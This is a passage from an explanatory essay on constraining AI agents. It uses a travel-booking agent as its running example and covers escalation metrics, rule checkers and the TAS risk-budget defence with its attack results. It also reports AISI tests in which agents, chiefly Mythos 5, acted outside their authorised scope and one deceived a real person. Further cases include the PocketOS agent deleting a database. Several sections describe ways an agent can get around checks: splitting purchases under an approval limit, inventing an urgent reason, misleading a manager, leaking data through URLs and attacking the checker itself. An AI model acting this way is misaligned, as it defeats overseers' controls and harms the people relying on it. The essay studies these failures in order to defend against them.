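They also propose ways to measure whether an agent escalates at the right times. Suppose an agent handles 100 cancelled trains, 20 of which need a manager. The agent escalates 40 cases, including 18 of those 20. Its *escalation recall* is $18/20=90\%$, and its *escalation precision* is $18/40=45\%$, assuming the manager's review made no difference in the other 22. An agent that escalated everything would have perfect recall, but the manager would have to handle all 100 cases.

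Armesto and Kolb, executives at a software company, present this as a framework and report no experiments. An envelope is also a document written in advance, so it will have gaps too. Its main advantage over the manual is that it has a default for those gaps. Any action that doesn't clearly meet the conditions goes to a person.

After the trip, somebody should decide whether the case needs a new rule. If the manager approved a flight because the employee was meeting an important client, that exception probably shouldn't apply to the next cancelled train. If the agent has escalated the same question six times and the manager has chosen the coach each time, the company should add coaches to the manual.

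## What an agent can still get wrong inside its limits

A checker blocks calls that break a rule, and an envelope sends doubtful ones to a person. All other calls go ahead, so a travel-booking agent can still cause harm using only calls that pass.

### One permitted tool that can do almost anything

A distance check or a seat search does one thing, but many agents also have a web browser or a *shell*, a tool that runs any command the agent writes. Suppose the railway has no booking service that software can call, so the company adds a browser to the agent's permission list. That one entry lets the agent visit any website and do whatever the employee's saved logins allow there.

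A checker has little to test when an agent acts by clicking on web pages. The agent might buy a ticket with `click(element=17)` and open the next page of results with `click(element=18)`, and the checker can't distinguish the two without the page's contents. Even opening a page can leak data, because the agent can put a passport number in the address it requests.

In July 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, was testing how well agents could attack simulated computer networks when some of the agents acted on real systems outside the simulation. AISI had given them live internet access so they could download tools. According to OpenAI, which made one of the models involved, the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but didn't include rules for using the open internet. AISI thinks this omission may have contributed.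 Scientific American notes that AISI had deliberately connected the agents' isolated environment to the internet, so they didn't break out of it.

The best remedy is to replace the browser with a narrow tool, such as `book_train(origin, destination, date)`, whose code operates the railway's website for the agent. If that isn't practical, the company could, for example, block every site except the railway's and give the agent a prepaid card with $150 on it. AISI similarly concluded from its own tests that evaluators should have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

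Narrow tools take work to build, and one that relies on a railway's website breaks when the railway redesigns it. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) describes a survey in which only a quarter of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers chose explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, making it the least common choice. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says this is because companies don't want to disrupt a useful agent, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but rarely do.

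### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Suppose a manager has to approve any booking over $600. The agent needs a $900 return ticket, so it buys two single tickets for $450 each. Both purchases pass the check, although together they cost more than the agent may spend without approval.

Nobody can review every combination of tool calls in advance. With twelve tools, there are $12^5=248{,}832$ possible sequences of five calls, ignoring their arguments. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that 77% of respondents to a survey by the security company Salt Security said their agents chain actions in sequences that no single team designed.

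A checker can catch the split ticket if it judges the situation a call would create instead of the call alone. Let $s$ record what has happened so far, and let $f(s,a)$ be the situation after action $a$. If $H$ is the set of forbidden situations, the checker allows $a$ only when

$$f(s,a)\notin H.$$

Here $s$ would include the total spent on the trip. The first ticket brings the total to $450 and passes. The second would bring it to $900, so the checker refers it to the manager.

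Somebody still has to define $H$, which is easy for a spending total but hard for something like "the client can work out that the employee is ill." The record also has to cover every agent involved. If one agent buys the outward ticket and another buys the return, and their checkers don't share a record, each checker counts only $450. According to Scientific American, some agents in AISI's tests left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse, so a record that restarts with each run can miss part of the sequence.

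### Facts the agent makes up

Many rules depend on a fact, and sometimes the agent supplies that fact. Suppose the booking tool has a `reason` argument and the checker permits business class whenever that argument describes something urgent. An agent can write "client emergency" and get the seat even if there is no emergency. This weakness explains the invented reasons that Anand and colleagues found in their travel experiments. The model may be filling in a required field with plausible text, as language models often do, without intending to deceive anyone.

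Their remedy is to require the recorded history to establish the condition, whatever the agent claims. The same idea works for other conditions, as long as the evidence comes from somewhere the agent can't write to:

| Condition | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The trip is urgent | The agent's `reason` argument | The employee's original request |
| Economy is full | The agent's summary of a search | The checker's own query to the fare database |
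| A manager has approved | A message in which the agent mentions approval | An entry that only the manager can make |

An agent can still influence the history. It could ask the employee, "Is this trip urgent? If so, I can book business class." Most people would see which answer gets the better seat, and the history would then contain an urgent reason in the employee's own words. The company could count only what the employee wrote before the agent raised the subject, or ask a manager to confirm. The employee might also lie in the original request, but companies face that problem even without agents.

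### What the agent tells people

A checker can control who receives a message and keep labelled data out of it, but it usually can't tell whether the message is true. For example, an agent might ask the travel manager to approve a flight that the manual forbids, claiming that the client insists on meeting in person when the client never said so. If the manager makes an exception, the checker correctly allows the flight. Escalation therefore works only as well as the information given to the person deciding.

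An agent can mislead outsiders too. AISI called a series of actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model its clearest example yet of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to. Scientific American reports that the person rejected what the agent sent and that AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

For routine messages, the best remedy is a template that software fills in from the booking records. For escalations, the checker can write the request instead of the agent, listing the proposed call, the rule that blocks it and the relevant search results. The agent's argument can go underneath, marked as the agent's. Claude Code's automatic reviewer is stricter and ignores the agent's explanations.

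Templates don't work for an agent whose job is conversation. A second model could compare each claim with the tool results before the agent sends a message, much as Cao and colleagues did with finished transcripts. This check would catch "economy is sold out" when the search showed twelve seats, but it relies on a model's judgement and gives no guarantee. It also can't disprove claims about things no tool has looked up, such as what the client said on the phone.

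### Small risks over many steps

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still be unreliable over a long task. If each step goes right with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, the chance that all fifty go right is

$$0.99^{50}\approx 0.61.$$

An agent with an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each step makes at least one mistake in about 39% of its fifty-step tasks. To have a 95% chance of finishing without one, it would need a risk of only about 0.1% per step.

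The calculation is a rough guide, because real mistakes tend to cluster in difficult tasks and many of them do no damage. If only four of the fifty steps change anything, and a bad lookup doesn't lead to a bad booking, the chance of avoiding a harmful mistake is $0.99^4\approx0.96$. A company can therefore greatly reduce this risk by making most tools read-only and checking calls to the others more carefully.

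### A shared risk budget

A risk limit for each call doesn't prevent accumulation, since fifty calls can each stay just below the limit. In a paper from November 2026, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, propose giving the whole task a single budget for risk. Their system, TAS, works like this:

1. Before a step goes ahead, the model drafts several possible outputs for it.
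2. TAS gives each output a cost. It combines fixed rules, such as whether a call contains secrets or goes to an outside address, with a separate scorer's rating of the risk in context.
3. It averages the costs of the worst outputs, giving the very worst the most weight.
4. If this figure is within the remaining budget, the step goes ahead and TAS subtracts its cost.
5. If the figure is too high, TAS rejects the step and the agent tries another. After repeated failures, for example three, TAS gives a standard safe reply and ends the task.

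If $B$ is the budget, $C_t$ the cost so far and $\widehat M_t$ the figure from the third step, the test is

$$\widehat M_t\le B-C_t.$$

Suppose the travel-booking agent has used 14 of its budget of 20 and tries to send an email that has a 95% chance of using 1 more and a 5% chance of using 9. TAS rejects the email because the worst 5% of cases would use 9 and the agent has 6 left, even though the average is only 1.4. TAS would have allowed the same email at the start of the task.

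The researchers tested TAS on the ASB benchmark with four large models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the four models. A direct attack puts the malicious instruction in the user's prompt, while an indirect attack puts it in material from a tool.

| Version | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
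|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.9 | 48.6 |
| Full TAS | 45.2 | 29.7 |
| Without tracking how risk passes between steps | 57.2 | 37.8 |
| Using average risk instead of the worst cases | 78.9 | 46.8 |
| Without the budget | 85.5 | 55.0 |

TAS barely changed average performance on ordinary tasks (63.6% with it, 61.8% without), but nearly half of the direct attacks still succeeded. As expected, protection disappeared without the budget, since the budget lets TAS refuse a step. The result for average risk suggests that a budget does little good if it ignores rare, severe outcomes.

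Pan and colleagues also compared TAS with other defences on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, TAS cut successful attacks from 47.5% to 3.9%, while Progent cut them only to 46.5%. Progent's developers had reported far better protection with the same model and benchmark. The two teams may have given Progent different policies, so this comparison is weak evidence that TAS is better.

The attack results also don't show how well a budget would control the innocent mistakes in the fifty-step calculation. An agent on a long task could run out of budget without doing anything wrong. If each harmless call adds 0.5 to the total, fifty calls add 25, more than the budget of about 20 that worked best in these experiments. Pan and colleagues found that smaller budgets improved safety but blocked more harmless steps, so a company would probably have to set a different budget for each kind of task.

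### Agents outside their authorised scope

AISI's tests give the best-documented record from 2026 of agents exceeding their scope. AISI identified 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent between 25 and 28 July.

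Based on these figures, Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The other five models stayed within scope in all 44 of their runs. The runs weren't fully independent, so the difference between models is hard to interpret.

The tests were also very different from office work. AISI had asked the agents to hack and had switched off classifiers that normally restrict such activity. It thinks nearly impossible tasks may have pushed the agents to be more "creative", according to Infosecurity Magazine, and its monitoring wasn't designed to track the tests in real time. A company therefore can't use the rates to predict how often a travel-booking agent would exceed its scope. But the tests do show that a capable agent may cross a stated boundary when it can't finish the task within it. The PocketOS agent similarly deleted a database while trying to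 fix a problem in routine work.

### What companies report

Surveys cover more ordinary uses of agents, but they are much less precise. In Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026), 49.8% of respondents confirmed or suspected that in the past year an agent had done something their organisation did not intend, expect or explicitly authorise. Of those, 53.9% reported a call or transaction involving an outside service, 41.9% reported that an agent had changed or deleted data, and 32.5% reported access to data the agent should not have had. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) adds that 49.7% reported changes to configurations or permissions.

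The survey had more than 380 respondents, all security and technology professionals. If Salt Security had drawn them at random, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, but other problems matter more:

- Salt Security sells products for securing agents, so it benefits from alarming results.
- The 49.8% combines confirmed cases with suspicions. Campus Technology's headline nevertheless states that half of companies "confirm" unauthorised actions.
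- An unexpected action need not be harmful. An agent that found a cheaper train by an unusual route might count.
- The figure covers organisations with at least one case, so it doesn't show how often agents go wrong. A company that runs fifty agents has more chances to report a case than a company with one.

Only 12.5% of respondents could consistently trace the full sequence of actions for all their agents, so they may have missed some incidents and wrongly suspected others.

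Other surveys give similar figures for different questions. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of respondents said agents had exceeded their permissions and 8% said this had never happened. Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) takes its 65% figure from a survey of 202 people. Vendors were also involved in both surveys. Together, the surveys make it likely that unauthorised actions are common among companies that use agents, but they are weak evidence for any particular percentage.

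### Better limits or better-behaved models

One reading of these cases is that companies need stronger limits outside the model. AISI's agents had a stated scope but an open internet connection, and the PocketOS agent had an instruction but a powerful token. In both cases, the software let the agent cross a limit that existed only in words. Help Net Security argues more generally that a permission list enforced from outside still holds when the agent misbehaves. According to Infosecurity Magazine, AISI now recommends that evaluators block out-of-scope actions in real time and design tests assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its scope.

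In the Salt Security survey, only 17.5% of companies could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly in live use. Another 56.1% could step in by hand within minutes, Campus Technology reports, but that would have been too slow to stop the PocketOS agent, which acted in about nine seconds.

On the other reading, limits can't replace a model that is disposed to respect them. An agent that invents an urgent reason is trying to get around the rule, and if the checker stops it, the agent may try a misleading email next. A rule about emails would have the same problem as any other ban, because the agent could move to the nearest unblocked strategy. An agent that respected the purpose of the rule would neither invent the reason nor send the email.

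OpenAI gives some evidence that training can change how often models exceed their scope. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports the model's safety tests, calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour.

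These are the developer's own tests, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. They also don't show how Astra would behave on a nearly impossible hacking task like AISI's. If a company gives the better model three times as many tasks and it misbehaves half as often per task, there will still be one and a half times as many incidents. OpenAI is also broadly deploying monitoring for misaligned behaviour, so it isn't relying on training alone.

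The evidence for limits enforced outside the agent is strongest where a company can define the forbidden act exactly in software. A token that can't delete storage volumes stops every deletion, regardless of the agent's dispositions. Companies can't write exact rules for messages, invented facts and new combinations, so the case for relying on dispositions is strongest there. The AISI incident supports both approaches, because a network block could have stopped the out-of-scope actions, but a model that stayed within the scope stated in its prompt wouldn't have needed one. The incident doesn't show that enforced limits fail, since the agents never had to defeat any.

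### Whether limits hold as capability grows

Some limits don't get weaker as models improve. Code that blocks a booking until a distance check has run will block it for any agent, just as a $150 prepaid card won't cover a $180 flight. But a more capable agent may find better ways to use what the limits allow. It could write a more persuasive message to the travel manager, or find a harmful sequence of permitted calls that a weaker agent would miss. AISI found its agents more persistent than it had expected.

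A very capable agent might also attack the checker, which is software and can have security flaws. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If a company gives such a model a shell on the same machine as the checker, the checker is secure only if the model can't find a flaw in that machine. The risk is much smaller if the checker and the passwords are on a separate machine and the agent can interact with that machine only by proposing one of four narrow tool calls.

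Detecting violations may also become harder. AISI reads transcripts by hand to check that cheating hasn't inflated its published results, and reports that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results. It acknowledges that it can't guarantee this, since reviewers can count only the cheating they recognise.
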